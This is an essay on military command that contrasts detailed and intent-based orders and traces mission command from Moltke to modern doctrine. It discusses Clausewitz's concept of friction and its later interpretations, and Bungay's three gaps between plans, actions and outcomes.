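# Friction and the gaps between plans, actions and outcomes as the case for intent-based orders

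## Detailed orders and intent-based orders

Armies use two broad kinds of orders, detailed and intent-based. In a detailed order, the commander specifies what to do and how to do it. In an intent-based order, the commander states what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to the recipient within stated boundaries. *Intent* here means the result the commander wants and the purpose it serves, expressed clearly enough to guide choices that nobody foresaw. NATO armies call command by intent-based orders *mission command*. The practice descends from the Prussian and German *Auftragstaktik*, a word built on *Auftrag*, which means task or mission.

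The choice matters because plans go wrong. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war, used the word *friction* for everything that makes action harder and less certain in practice than on paper. Stephen Bungay, a management writer and military historian, drew on this idea to identify three gaps between plans, actions and outcomes, and he recommends intent-based orders to deal with them. Anyone who hands a plan to someone else faces the same choice, whether a head office instructing a branch or a person giving a long task to an AI system.

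### One hill, two orders

Take a constructed case. A battalion of several hundred soldiers has to cross a river by a stone bridge just after dawn. Enemy machine guns on a hill overlook the bridge, so the battalion commander sends one company, a little over a hundred soldiers, to take the hill first. As a detailed order, this might run:

> Leave the quarry at 0200 and go up the eastern track in single file, 1 Platoon leading. The mortars will fire on the summit from 0430 to 0440. At 0440, 1 and 2 Platoons assault from the east while 3 Platoon gives covering fire from the tree line. Dig in on the summit, facing north. Stay there until I send further orders.

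As an intent-based order:

> The battalion crosses the river by the stone bridge at 0600. Take the hill by dawn, so that the enemy cannot fire on us as we cross. You have the mortars from 0400. Do not go west of the railway without asking me, because A Company will be firing into that ground. Choose your own route and timing, and tell me by 2200 what you mean to do.

By 0500 the company holds the hill. Engineers then discover that the stone bridge is too weak for the battalion's vehicles, and the battalion heads for another bridge two kilometres upstream. The company's captain, whose radio link to the battalion has failed, hears this from a passing patrol.

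Under the detailed order, she stays on the summit, facing north. She may suspect that the hill no longer matters, but the order did not mention a crossing, so she cannot tell what matters instead. She can send a runner for new instructions, but leaving the hill before they arrive would mean disobeying on a guess. But the battalion commander knows exactly where the company is, so he can arrange mortar fire and other units' movements around it.

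Under the intent-based order, she can work out for herself where the enemy could fire on the new bridge from. If it is this hill, she stays. If it is a ridge further upstream, she can move the company there and report once the radio works. Such a move is local adaptation, a change of method made without prior approval to serve the same intent. If the new bridge had been west of the railway, she would have had to ask before crossing the boundary. If she does move, the battalion commander may be wrong about where his company is until her report gets through.

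Even armies that favour intent-based orders set conditions for such a move. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, a study by a German Army officer, separates three degrees of freedom. The first is choosing how to carry out the mission, which needs no special justification, so our captain could have climbed the western slope. The second is departing from the mission itself, which German doctrine allows only when the situation has fundamentally changed, speed is needed and the superior cannot decide in time. The test is whether the superior would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. The subordinate still works within the superior's intent, reports as soon as possible and answers for the decision. The third is acting outside the intent altogether, for instance to spare a unit losses out of all proportion to what it could contribute.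 Sonnenberger treats this last freedom as a logical but uncodified extension of the German rule.

The two orders above are pure forms. A commander can add a reason to a detailed order or fix a few particulars in an intent-based one. The US Army calls an intent-based order a *mission order*, and its manual *Mission Command* (2019) describes it as a technique for writing orders, not a separate type. The right amount of detail can also change within an operation. When helicopters land troops, the flight and landing need exact timing, while the orders for the ground fighting afterwards need less detail.

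### From Jena to Königgrätz

Histories of intent-based orders usually begin with Prussia's disastrous defeat by the French at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October 1806. Sonnenberger opens with the historian Robert Citino's account of Jena, in which Prussian infantry halted to form line, as if on a parade ground, within range of French skirmishers. On the French side, Marshal Ney took a risk by pushing his troops between two other marshals' forces without orders. His leading units outran their neighbours, who had to fight their way up to relieve him.

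Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, who led the reform of the Prussian army after the defeat, studied the French example closely. According to Goertemaker's *Helmuth von Moltke und das militärische Führungsdenken im 19. Jahrhundert*, Scharnhorst wanted subordinate officers as well as the high command to be ready to take surprising, independent action within set limits, and he wanted officers to be trained accordingly.

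Sources disagree about how directly mission command follows from this. The US Army presents Auftragstaktik as a result of the reforms after Jena. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, rejects that and dates the origin to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia. His cabinet order of that December told generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors", on the ground that it killed both independence and the enjoyment of service. The later date seems better, because the idea that came out of Jena went largely unused for decades. Goertemaker himself writes that the army soon forgot the reformers' educational demands, and that some officers began showing off their lack of education.

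Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and directed the campaign of 1866 against Austria, which he won at Königgrätz. Two years later he wrote the king a memoir of the campaign, which was unusually self-critical for a victor. Bungay notes in *Strategy as Intent* (2011) that Moltke excused two Austrian generals who had advanced on their own initiative, exposed their flanks and so helped him win. Moltke argued that people have to take risks in the confusion of war, and that the same attack could have reversed the result if it had come earlier in the day or with the rest of the Austrian army behind it.

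Yet in the same memoir, as Bungay points out, Moltke criticised his own senior commanders for giving too little direction and junior ones for going their own way. Prussian subordinates acting on their own had repeatedly got into difficulties and lost men unnecessarily. Moltke forgave independence in the enemy, but in his own army it was combined with too little direction. He objected to that combination because his officers were acting independently without knowing what the army was trying to do. His solution was for every level to understand enough of the higher command's intentions to be guided by them when it acted alone, rather than to restrict his officers.

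### Moltke's guidance of 1869

Moltke turned that proposal into instructions in 1869, in a document for senior officers whose title Bungay translates as *Guidance for Large Unit Commanders*. It starts from the premise that commanders work under uncertainty and often decide on little more than guesswork, so the one thing they can make certain is their own decision. Most of what later armies took from the document is in three of its rules.

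The first is not to plan beyond the circumstances one can foresee. Moltke observed that war changes quickly and that troops rarely carry out in full any directions that cover a long period in much detail. He made the same point in his 1871 essay "On Strategy", where he wrote that no operational plan "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (translated by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell, as reproduced on the quotation site WIST). The popular version is that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Moltke's reason was that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it.

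The popular version makes planning sound futile, while Moltke's own sentence limits how far ahead a plan can reach. He did plan within that limit. According to the US Army's account, he made an exception for the initial mobilisation and concentration of forces, which a staff could calculate beforehand.

His second rule is that an order should contain everything subordinates need to achieve the purpose but cannot determine for themselves, and nothing else. In the hill order, the captain cannot work out when the battalion will cross or where A Company will be firing, so both belong in the order. She can work out which track to climb, probably better than the battalion commander can from a map, so the order should leave that to her. A battalion commander who left out A Company's fire to give the captain freedom would break the rule, as would one who dictated her marching formation.

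Orders should therefore become longer and more detailed as they pass down the chain of command. Moltke wanted them shortest and most general at the top, with each level below adding whatever detail it thought necessary. He also warned that a leader who takes over work at lower levels more or less does without other people's efforts, and takes on more tasks than he can carry out. The second rule spread well beyond Prussia. Under a very similar rule in the US Army's field regulations of 1905, an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate".

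The third rule is that subordinates must fully understand the purpose of the order, so that they can keep pursuing it when circumstances force them to depart from their instructions. In the hill example, the purpose is stated in the clause beginning "so that the enemy cannot fire on us". The rule works only if the purpose outranks the task, and careless wording can leave that unclear. Clemens Spohn, writing in a German military journal in 1907, described a battalion that was ordered both to occupy a hill and to protect its regiment, but could not do both. In the English text in Tactical Notebook, a major who stayed on the hill would fail in the second part of his order, and one who left it to defend the flank would violate the first. Spohn added that few older officers had escaped such contradictory orders. If the order had presented the hill as a means of protecting the regiment, the major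 would have known to give up the hill.

An officer can believe that he has made the purpose plain when he has not. The *backbrief* developed as a way to catch this mistake. Before acting, the recipient explains what they have understood and what they will do. Bungay describes it as part of a chain. A commander briefs the level below on what to achieve and why, face to face where possible, and that level decides what it intends to do and reports back. The intent-based order above ends with a request for a backbrief. If the captain replied at 2200 that she would capture the summit and then chase the retreating enemy northwards, the battalion commander would learn that she had missed the point about the bridge, with four hours left to correct the misunderstanding at the quarry.

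The US Army's manual reprints an exchange from the American Civil War that has much the same form, although it predates Moltke's guidance. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and to damage the enemy's resources. He declined to set a plan of campaign, left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", and asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within days with his plan and restated Grant's purpose in his own words. He inferred from that purpose that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general.

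### Mission command in American and British doctrine

The German army did not accept intent-based orders at once. Opponents known as "normal-tacticians" wanted standard, binding procedures because they doubted that an army could decentralise anything as complicated as an infantry attack under modern fire. Official doctrine went against them in the field manual of 1888, but the argument continued into the twentieth century. The word Auftragstaktik came later than the practice. The Australian article finds it in military publications of the 1890s, while Sonnenberger traces it back only to 1906.

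American interest in German methods grew after the Second World War. *War Without Policy*, a study of Clausewitz and the German army, explains that these methods appealed to soldiers thinking about a conventional war in Europe because they seemed to offer a way to attack successfully and quickly with fewer resources than the enemy. In the 1980s mission orders became part of the US Army's main operations manual. Roosevelt's *Army Doctrine Change Reflects Commander-Centric Operations* reported at the time that the first change to the manual's 2008 edition replaced the phrase "command and control" with "mission command". The 2019 text brought the old phrase back because "mission command" had come to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a technical system, and leaders no longer agreed on what it required them to do.

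*Brits on a Mission*, another article from the Australian Army's research centre, describes how the British corps in Germany relied on meticulous plans and disciplined obedience in the 1970s and 1980s. Its commanders had prepared for years to fight a defensive battle on known ground, and they did not want battalion commanders to start showing initiative. General Sir Nigel Bagnall argued that defence alone could produce only a stalemate, and that breaking one required commanders at every level who could recognise an opening and use it. The change to intent-based orders took from roughly 1985 to 1995, against considerable resistance, and became secure when officers who had learned the new approach from the start of their training replaced those who had not.

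The current American text, Army Doctrine Publication 6-0, dates from July 2019. It defines mission command as the approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation" and bases it on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

The commander's intent states the operation's purpose and the conditions that should exist when it ends. Commanders prepare it personally, in no more than a short paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Disciplined initiative means following the order until it no longer suits the situation, then acting to achieve the intent and reporting when possible. The manual makes this a duty, not merely a permission. Subordinates should first try to reach the commander if there is time. If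 they are unsure whether to wait and an opportunity is slipping away, they should act, provided they stay within the intent. Commanders may delegate authority but remain responsible, so they keep checking how subordinates use it.

The British list of principles partly overlaps with the American one. In the foreword to the Centre for Army Leadership's 2024 collection, *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991*, Major General Zac Stenning lists unity of command, freedom of action, trust, mutual understanding, responsibility, and a separate responsibility to act to achieve the superior commander's intent. He refers readers to the 2022 edition of *Land Operations*, the army's main doctrine publication. *Mission Command*, a briefing by the army's think tank, CHACR, gives the same six principles. The wording still varies, as the programme for the Centre for Army Leadership's *Leadership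 and Mission Command Conference* (2024) replaces the general principle of responsibility with "timely and effective decision making". Neither British version includes competence as a principle, although it comes first on the American list.

The British Army has since reopened the larger question too. According to *Brits on a Mission*, by March 2025 the war in Ukraine had opened every accepted idea to debate, and draft doctrine had begun to refer to a "relearned primacy of defence". The article predicted that mission command would survive the review, with more exceptions than before.

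## What Clausewitz meant by friction

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" is in a letter of 29 September 1806, less than three weeks before the battle of Jena. He meant little more by it than obstruction by colleagues. He was in the field with a Prussian grenadier battalion, writing to his future wife, Marie von Brühl, about his teacher Scharnhorst, who was trying without success to get the army to act boldly. The army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) quotes his complaint that Scharnhorst was "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others".

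Over the next six years he broadened the term. In an 1811 lecture he also applied it to chance events. An essay he sent to the Prussian crown prince in 1812 listed eight causes of friction, including rumours, supply troubles and people's tendency to abandon a well-considered plan once they see a battlefield. By the time he died in 1831, the idea appeared throughout *On War*, the unfinished manuscript his widow published. He explains it most directly in chapters 7 and 8, the short final chapters of Book One.

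### Why simple things are difficult

Clausewitz writes in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He uses "simple" to mean easy to understand. Anyone can see that a battalion ought to reach a crossroads by noon, and no part of getting it there seems to need talent. People who have never seen war therefore cannot imagine what a general finds so hard, which is that small difficulties accumulate.

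Clausewitz first illustrates friction with an ordinary journey. A traveller has two stages left at the end of the day. They should be easy, since they cover only four or five leagues on a high road, with fresh horses at each posting station. But at the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor and night falls. After a great deal of trouble, he is glad to reach the next station, even though the lodging there is miserable.

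The traveller meets no enemy or disaster, has a reasonable plan, and does find somewhere to sleep. Clausewitz concludes that countless petty circumstances, too small to write into a plan, make people "fall short of the mark". Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, replaces the horses with an airline flight. The plane arrives late, goes to a different gate and then needs maintenance. Finally, the crew reach the legal limit on their working hours and the airline cancels the flight. Unlike the original story, this version shows how delays that are each tolerable can add up until the plan fails completely.

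Clausewitz then turns to the army itself. In theory, discipline binds a battalion into a single piece and a commander of proven zeal answers for carrying out the order, so the battalion should turn like a beam on an iron pin. In practice it remains a number of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay or some irregularity. Danger and physical exertion make this so much worse that Clausewitz ranks them among its greatest causes. He borrows the word friction from mechanics, but notes that an army has friction everywhere, because every part consists of people, and not just at a few points where an engineer could find it, as in a machine.

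Friction meets chance everywhere, and Clausewitz gives the weather as an example of chance. Fog stops an army from discovering the enemy in time, a battery from firing at the right moment and a report from reaching the general. Rain makes a battalion late, because it has to march for perhaps eight hours instead of three, and bogs down the cavalry in heavy ground so that they cannot charge properly.

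Clausewitz compares action in war to movement in a resistant medium. Walking is the most natural thing a person does, but a person up to the neck in water cannot do it easily or regularly. He likens a sound theorist of war to a swimming teacher who demonstrates the strokes on dry land, where they look grotesque to anyone who forgets about the water. Theorists who have never been in the water themselves teach only what everybody already knows, which is how to walk.

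Friction in these pages is a property of the conditions in which people act, which is different from a mistake. In the example of the hill and the bridge, nobody made a mistake when the captain's radio failed, and the bridge may always have been too weak for the vehicles. Garard compares the shortfall between plan and result, which friction causes, to *ullage*, the wine trade's word for the empty space in a bottle that is not quite full.

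### Will, experience and habit

In his summary in Chapter 8, Clausewitz names danger, bodily exertion, information and friction as the four things that make war a resistant medium. He then says that one can group their hindering effects under the single notion of a "general friction". He therefore uses "friction" narrowly for the resistance inside one's own forces, the battalion and its individuals, and broadly for everything that distinguishes real war from war on paper. Information is on the list because so much of it is uncertain or wrong, and people have to act on it anyway.

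Clausewitz offers commanders fairly modest remedies for friction. One is force of will, which overcomes it but also damages the army. An iron will, he writes, "crushes the obstacles, but certainly the machine along with them". A general who drives exhausted troops to the crossroads by noon may have no battalion fit to use when they get there.

Experience also helps a general deal with friction. A good general knows about friction, so that he can overcome it where possible and does not expect more precision than it allows. Clausewitz adds that the general most impressed by friction is not the best one, and that many experienced generals are over-anxious. Experience should produce tact, a practised judgement that an officer cannot learn from theory and that lets him sense that a course will not work before he can explain why.

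The only general "oil" Clausewitz accepts for the military machine is an army's habituation to war. Habit strengthens the body under exertion, the mind in danger and the judgement against first impressions. He compares it to the way the pupil widens in a dark room and the eye gradually makes out objects, while a novice sees only pitch-black night. No general can give his army this habit at once. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, but an army that holds realistic ones is better off than one that only drills. Realistic exercises let people meet the causes of friction once before they face them in war. A young soldier who has never been worn out tends to take unusual fatigue as a sign that somebody in charge has blundered, and loses heart. Clausewitz also suggests that an army long at peace bring in a few foreign officers who have fought recently, or send some of its own to where the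 fighting is.

Chapters 7 and 8 give no advice about how to write orders, intent-based or otherwise. The closest they come is saying that exercises should call on the judgement, circumspection and even resolution of "the separate leaders". Such exercises would help an army whether or not it delegated, since a captain under a detailed order still has to think clearly under pressure. Elsewhere in *On War*, as Garard points out, Clausewitz describes a second way to reduce friction, which tends to count against intent-based orders. He calls it *methodism*, meaning settled routine, and says that the readiness and precision it produces make the military machine run more easily.

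Later readers of Clausewitz made the step from friction to delegated command. Samuels (2014) makes it explicitly in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*. He treats every system of command as a response to friction, and concludes that leaving the method to subordinates is probably the best response if war is chaotic. His conclusion also requires that subordinates normally know the local situation better than their commander, and that they are able and willing to act on what they know. Both are often true, but neither follows from friction. If the least important member of a battalion can upset the plan, the battalion might need freer orders, or it might just need more practice.

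### Eight sources, and low cloud over Baghdad

Clausewitz left the contents of general friction untidy. His list in chapter 8 ends with friction, as one ingredient of a larger thing also called friction, while a similar list in chapter 3 ends with chance. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, keeps both as separate ingredients and then searches the rest of *On War* for more. He arrives at eight sources:

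1. danger, which impairs clear thinking and effective action
2. physical exertion, which does the same
3. uncertain and imperfect information
4. friction in the narrow sense, the resistance within one's own forces
5. chance events that nobody could readily foresee
6. physical and political limits on the use of force
7. the unpredictability of interaction with an enemy who has a will of his own
8. a poor fit between the ends of a war and the means

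Watts compiled this list himself, separately from the one Clausewitz drew up for the crown prince, and he says it goes well beyond most readings of the book. The last three entries extend the idea far past Clausewitz's example of a traveller without horses. Watts's example of a poor fit between ends and means is Vietnam, where search-and-destroy operations and the gradual bombing of the North were unsuited to building a South Vietnamese nation that could defend itself.

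Watts examined the Gulf War of 1991 to find out whether friction still existed in modern war. He knew the war well from his work on the US Air Force's survey of the air campaign. The American-led coalition had satellites, precision weapons and the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs. Low cloud over Baghdad spoiled over half of the F-117 attacks scheduled for the war's second and third nights, which pilots either abandoned or carried out without success. On 25 February, the second day of the ground offensive, every F-117 sortie was cancelled because of the weather. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, the coalition's chief air planner, came to regard weather as his "number-one problem", which implies that he thought it worse than the Iraqi air force. Watts compares this with the view of Haywood Hansell, who had helped to plan the bombing of Germany in the Second World War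 and thought weather a greater obstacle than the Luftwaffe.

Air crews had other difficulties like those of Clausewitz's traveller. On the third day, several F-111F bombers turned back because their crews could not find their refuelling tankers. After three days, commanders moved most bombing up to medium altitude, out of reach of Iraqi guns and short-range missiles, and pilots dropping unguided bombs by eye became markedly less accurate. Watts had met nearly all of these problems himself when he flew over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968.

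There is good evidence that friction affected even a force with every technical advantage in 1991. The coalition won easily but still lost much of its planned effort to cloud, a cause Clausewitz would have recognised. The evidence is much weaker on how much friction there was, and Watts admits that nobody has a scale for it. He compares 1991 with the German invasion of France in 1940 by how quickly each side could decide and how many workable options it had left, and judges that the imbalance between winner and loser was about as large in both. These measures are rough, as he says. His argument that relative friction decides battles is stronger, since the coalition had plenty of friction but the Iraqis had far more.

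The cloud counts as friction because the plan depended on a clear sky. If the planners had known for certain on Monday that cloud would cover Baghdad on Friday, they would have sent the aircraft elsewhere, and the cloud would have been a known fact to plan around, like the distance to the target, rather than friction.

### Does the idea cover too much?

If friction is whatever separates real war from war on paper, then every disappointment in war is an example of it, including a late battalion, a cloudy night and an unwinnable war. Watts acknowledges the recurring objection that the concept covers so much of war that it is of little use in analysing any of it.

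Clausewitz thought the effects of friction could not be measured, because they came largely from chance. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* describes how the American military analyst Trevor Dupuy disagreed and tried to measure them. Dupuy had noticed that small units suffer much higher casualty rates than large ones. In intensive combat, the rate for a company of 200 can be up to seventy times that of an army group of 100,000. Exposure accounts for a factor of about seven, because the company has a far larger share of its people in the front line. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which builds up as soldiers combine into larger formations and keeps their weapons from doing the harm they could do in theory. He found a steady pattern in earlier wars as well, and regarded the work as only a beginning.

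The pattern may be real, but it may not be due to friction alone. Dupuy allowed for exposure and called whatever remained friction. That remainder would also include any other differences between a company at the worst moment of its battle and an army group, and general friction is too broad a concept to rule any of them out.

Watts has two replies. The first is that Clausewitz had a reason for gathering such different things under one name. He wanted a bridge between war as theorists reasoned about it and war as it happened, and for that purpose the breadth is the point. The other reply concedes a good part of the objection. Watts agrees that it could help to break the concept into a few fundamental parts, and he cuts his eight sources down to three:

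- **Human limits.** People can only perceive, absorb and endure so much, and combat makes this worse.
- **Dispersed information.** What a decision needs is scattered over places, times and other people's heads, so some of it is always out of reach.
- **Nonlinear interaction.** The processes of combat can magnify tiny differences until nobody can predict the result.

Watts's new list puts danger and exertion under human limits. It has no separate entry for chance because he finds chance in all three of its categories. He says it remains to be seen whether the list will prove more useful, but it does seem an improvement, since its categories at least suggest different remedies. Rest and training help tired people, but they don't help a commander who lacks a fact known to a patrol leader ten kilometres away. Someone who diagnoses only "friction" doesn't yet know which of these problems they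 have, so they can't know what sort of order would help. Watts also thinks all three are built into war, so he doubts that better technology will remove them.

### Chaos and planning

Nonlinearity, the third item on Watts's shorter list, is a term from mathematics. A system is linear if its outputs are proportional to its inputs, so that a small push has a small effect, and if the whole equals the sum of its parts, so that one can solve the parts separately and add up the answers. A nonlinear system fails to meet at least one of these conditions. Some nonlinear systems are also *chaotic*, which means that immeasurably small differences at the start can lead to entirely different outcomes, even when the system follows fixed laws with no randomness.

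Watts describes a small computer model of a battle that behaves this way, built at the RAND Corporation by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa. Two sides, Red and Blue, wear each other down at each step in proportion to their numbers. Each side calls for reinforcements when the balance of strength or its own losses cross a set threshold, and gives up when they cross another. When Blue starts with 830 troops, Blue wins if Red starts with fewer than about 2,700 and Red wins above that, as one would expect. When Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 troops and lose with as many as 1,623. Between those numbers the winner keeps changing, so starting with more troops can turn a victory into a defeat.

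The erratic behaviour came from the decisions about reinforcements, which depended on how the battle was going. When the modellers fixed those decisions in advance, the erratic behaviour generally disappeared. This slightly complicates any direct argument from chaos to local freedom, because in this model reacting to events made the outcome unpredictable. But a predictable outcome isn't necessarily a good one, since a side that sticks to a fixed plan can lose predictably. The three modellers also warned against assuming that chaos in their equations and chaos on a battlefield are connected. Watts goes further and treats the model as suggestive evidence that they are.

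Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that Clausewitz already understood war as nonlinear, although he lacked the vocabulary. Beyerchen finds two ideas inside friction. One is resistance, the steady loss of effort that training, discipline and will must continually offset. The other is what engineers call noise, the garbling of orders on their way down the ranks and of reports on their way up. In both cases small causes can have large effects. In the proverb, a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, and Beyerchen's point is that nobody can calculate beforehand which nail will matter.

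Beyerchen's best evidence is an image from the first chapter of *On War*, where Clausewitz says that a theory of war must hover between three tendencies (violent passion, chance, and reason in the service of policy) like an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released over three equal magnets follows a long, intricate path, and repeating the experiment never produces the same path. Beyerchen does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. He also grants that Clausewitz saw some simple proportional relationships in war, usually with conditions attached, such as a smaller demand on the enemy meeting less resistance. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the US *Naval War College Review*, goes further and places complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

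Terence Holmes rejected this reading in 2007, arguing that Beyerchen had misinterpreted the passages he relied on and missed how much of *On War* is about planning. According to Holmes, Clausewitz knew that the enemy would react and concluded that a plan must predict those reactions and allow for them. On this view, friction makes any plan hard to carry out, so Clausewitz asks for a commander with the exceptional gifts needed to push it through.

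Samuels thinks both men are largely right, and uses the weather as an example. The atmosphere is a nonlinear system, but forecasts for the next few days can be quite accurate. We can also be almost certain that winter will be colder than summer, even though nobody can say more than a few days ahead whether it will snow on a particular day in January. So a system can be partly predictable even if it can't be predicted with certainty. Clausewitz could regard war as chaotic and still take planning very seriously, just as Moltke did when he warned against planning further ahead than one can foresee.

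This settles most of the disagreement. Samuels is a little hard on Beyerchen in saying that he treated chaotic systems as unpredictable by definition, since Beyerchen accepts that one can anticipate the general pattern of the pendulum's swing, though not its exact path. But the comparison with weather forecasting leaves out what Clausewitz stressed most when he wrote about interaction, which is that the enemy, unlike the weather, reacts. An enemy who guesses the plan will try to spoil it, and may do something stupid or brilliant that no record of past campaigns would suggest. Holmes's advice to predict the enemy's replies is sensible for the first reply or two, but how useful it is after that depends on the enemy.

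### Twenty steps

Arithmetic can illustrate Clausewitz's claim that difficulties accumulate, though he did not make the calculation himself. Suppose a plan has *n* necessary steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If there are 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the plan's chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it fails nearly two times in three.

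If the people on the spot can repair a fraction *r* of the failures, each step fails for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r) and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). When *r* is 0.8, each step's probability of success rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the 20-step plan succeeds about 82 times in 100.

| Steps in the plan | No repair (p = 0.95) | Four failures in five repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
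| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 70 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Intent-based orders should raise *r*, because knowing the purpose helps people mend a broken plan. But the formula depends only on the product of (1 − p) and (1 − r). Cutting the failure rate of each step from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, by rehearsal or by precise instructions, would do exactly as much good as repairing four failures in five. Having fewer steps would help just as much. The arithmetic therefore shows that long plans need some remedy, but the right-hand column doesn't establish that the remedy should be intent-based orders.

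Assuming that the steps are independent can make the estimate too low as well as too high. Suppose half of all days are clear, when each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and half are foggy, when the probability is 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but the plan now succeeds 82 per cent of the time on clear days and 15 per cent on foggy ones. Its overall success rate is 48 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent that the simple formula gives, because failures that share a cause are concentrated on the bad days. Under these conditions, a commander who can wait for a clear morning gains more than one who improves each step.

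Shared causes of failure do more harm to people's ability to make repairs. If people could mend four failures in five in any weather, the plan in this example would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. But the fog that stops the battery from firing also stops the messenger who would have reported it. If people can mend only one failure in five on foggy days, overall success drops to about 59 per cent. Repairs also use up time, fuel and patience that later steps may need, as they used up the airline crew's hours. Failures caused by an enemy are also not random, because the enemy looks for the step that is hardest to mend.

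The formula also differs from Clausewitz's example by counting a plan as a success only if every step succeeds, whereas his traveller still arrives, though he is late and sleeps badly. That strict standard may be fair for a river crossing that has to happen at 0600. But for many plans, late or partial success is worth having, and pⁿ understates the chance of a useful result.

The best-known use of this arithmetic comes from public administration, and it had the same weakness. In *Implementation* (1973; third edition, 1984), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a US Economic Development Administration programme meant to create jobs in Oakland, California, through public works. The programme met little opposition but still disappointed nearly everyone. Pressman and Wildavsky traced it through 30 decision points and counted 70 *clearances*, occasions when a separate participant had to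 agree before work could continue. They multiplied the probabilities and found that even if each clearance had a 99 per cent chance of being granted, the chance of getting all 70 would be slightly less than half. At 95 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent.

Many federal programmes do work, so something must be wrong with the calculation. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) varied its assumptions and found that the "proof" depended on them and on the method of calculation. He also found that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model only partly matched how programmes are carried out. He notes that an earlier critic had already dropped the assumption of independence.

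Suppose each of the 70 participants has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. Multiplying these chances gives the programme about one chance in six million of getting all 70 agreements. If its managers can go back to anyone who refuses, up to twice more and with the same 80 per cent chance each time, the probability rises to about 57 per cent. That figure is generous, because someone who has refused twice is probably less likely to agree than someone asked for the first time. But officials do ask again, and they also bargain, bundle approvals together and drop the parts of a programme that nobody will sign. The Oakland count is still useful because it shows how many people could hold the programme up. Like the traveller, though, a programme that is held up usually finishes late and achieves less than planned, and the formula leaves out such results because it allows only for complete success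 or complete failure.

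## Bungay's three gaps and his remedies

Bungay, a management consultant, came to friction while writing a book about the desert campaign of the Second World War. He wanted to know why the German army in North Africa adapted so quickly, and he concluded that it had inherited its way of working from Moltke. Historians usually credited the genius of its general, Erwin Rommel, but in an interview, Acumen's *Friktion blocks action*, Bungay calls that implausible because no leader can change the habits of 45,000 people overnight. He also concluded that the army's methods might help his clients, almost all of whom were struggling to turn strategy into action. He set out the argument in *The Art of Action* (2011).

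### Plans, actions and outcomes

For Bungay, carrying out a strategy means planning actions that should lead to certain outcomes, then making sure that people take those actions until the outcomes arrive. Plans, actions and outcomes form a triangle with a gap on each side. *Traction Heroes Ep. 29* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode, reproduces his definitions:

- The **knowledge gap** lies between plans and outcomes. It is the difference between what planners would like to know and what they do know.
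- The **alignment gap** lies between plans and actions. It is the difference between what those giving direction want people to do and what people do. (This is a management term, unrelated to "AI alignment".)
- The **effects gap** lies between actions and outcomes. It is the difference between what people expect their actions to achieve and what those actions do achieve.

In the example of the hill and the bridge, the battalion commander did not know that the bridge was too weak for his vehicles, which is a knowledge gap. The captain took the hill as the commander wanted, so there was no alignment gap. But taking the hill did not get the battalion across the river at that bridge, which is an effects gap.

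The example also shows that two sides of the triangle determine the third. If everyone does what the plan says and every action has the effect the planners expected, the outcome has to match the plan. Any difference between plan and outcome must therefore come from the alignment gap, the effects gap or both. The knowledge gap is one of their causes. Taking the hill had so little effect because the commander didn't know about the bridge, so counting the knowledge gap and the effects gap separately would count one problem twice.

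### From friction to the gaps

Bungay derives the gaps from people's limited knowledge and independent wills. The knowledge gap arises because people lack data about some things they could know, and because nobody could know others, such as the future.

The alignment gap arises when people pass on what they know. Recipients can misunderstand the words or miss the meaning behind them. Even when they grasp the meaning, they can reach a different conclusion about what matters in their part of the organisation. Their interests also differ, so they may try to do different things.

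All this happens before the organisation has any contact with the outside world. After that, the outcome also depends on how customers react and on competitors who want the organisation to fail. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Art of Action Quotes*, Bungay adds that, because of chance and nonlinearity, people can carry out a good plan exactly and still get effects they did not want.

Samuels ties each gap to a line in *On War*. He links the knowledge gap to Clausewitz's remark that the difficulty of seeing accurately makes things look entirely different from what one had expected, and the alignment gap to the remark that the least important member of a battalion can cause a delay. Both fit well. He links the effects gap to a line about decisive "details only known to those who were on the spot", but that line supports the knowledge gap equally well. Clausewitz's comments on the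 enemy's reactions would have supported the effects gap better.

Watts proposed three sources of friction: human limits, dispersed information and nonlinear interaction. One source can produce several of Bungay's gaps, because Watts lists causes, while Bungay lists the places where a plan falls short. This comparison is an interpretation, not part of Bungay's argument. Dispersed information keeps planners ignorant of local conditions and a subordinate ignorant of what the neighbouring unit is doing. Nonlinear interaction mainly widens the effects gap, but it also limits what planners could know beforehand.

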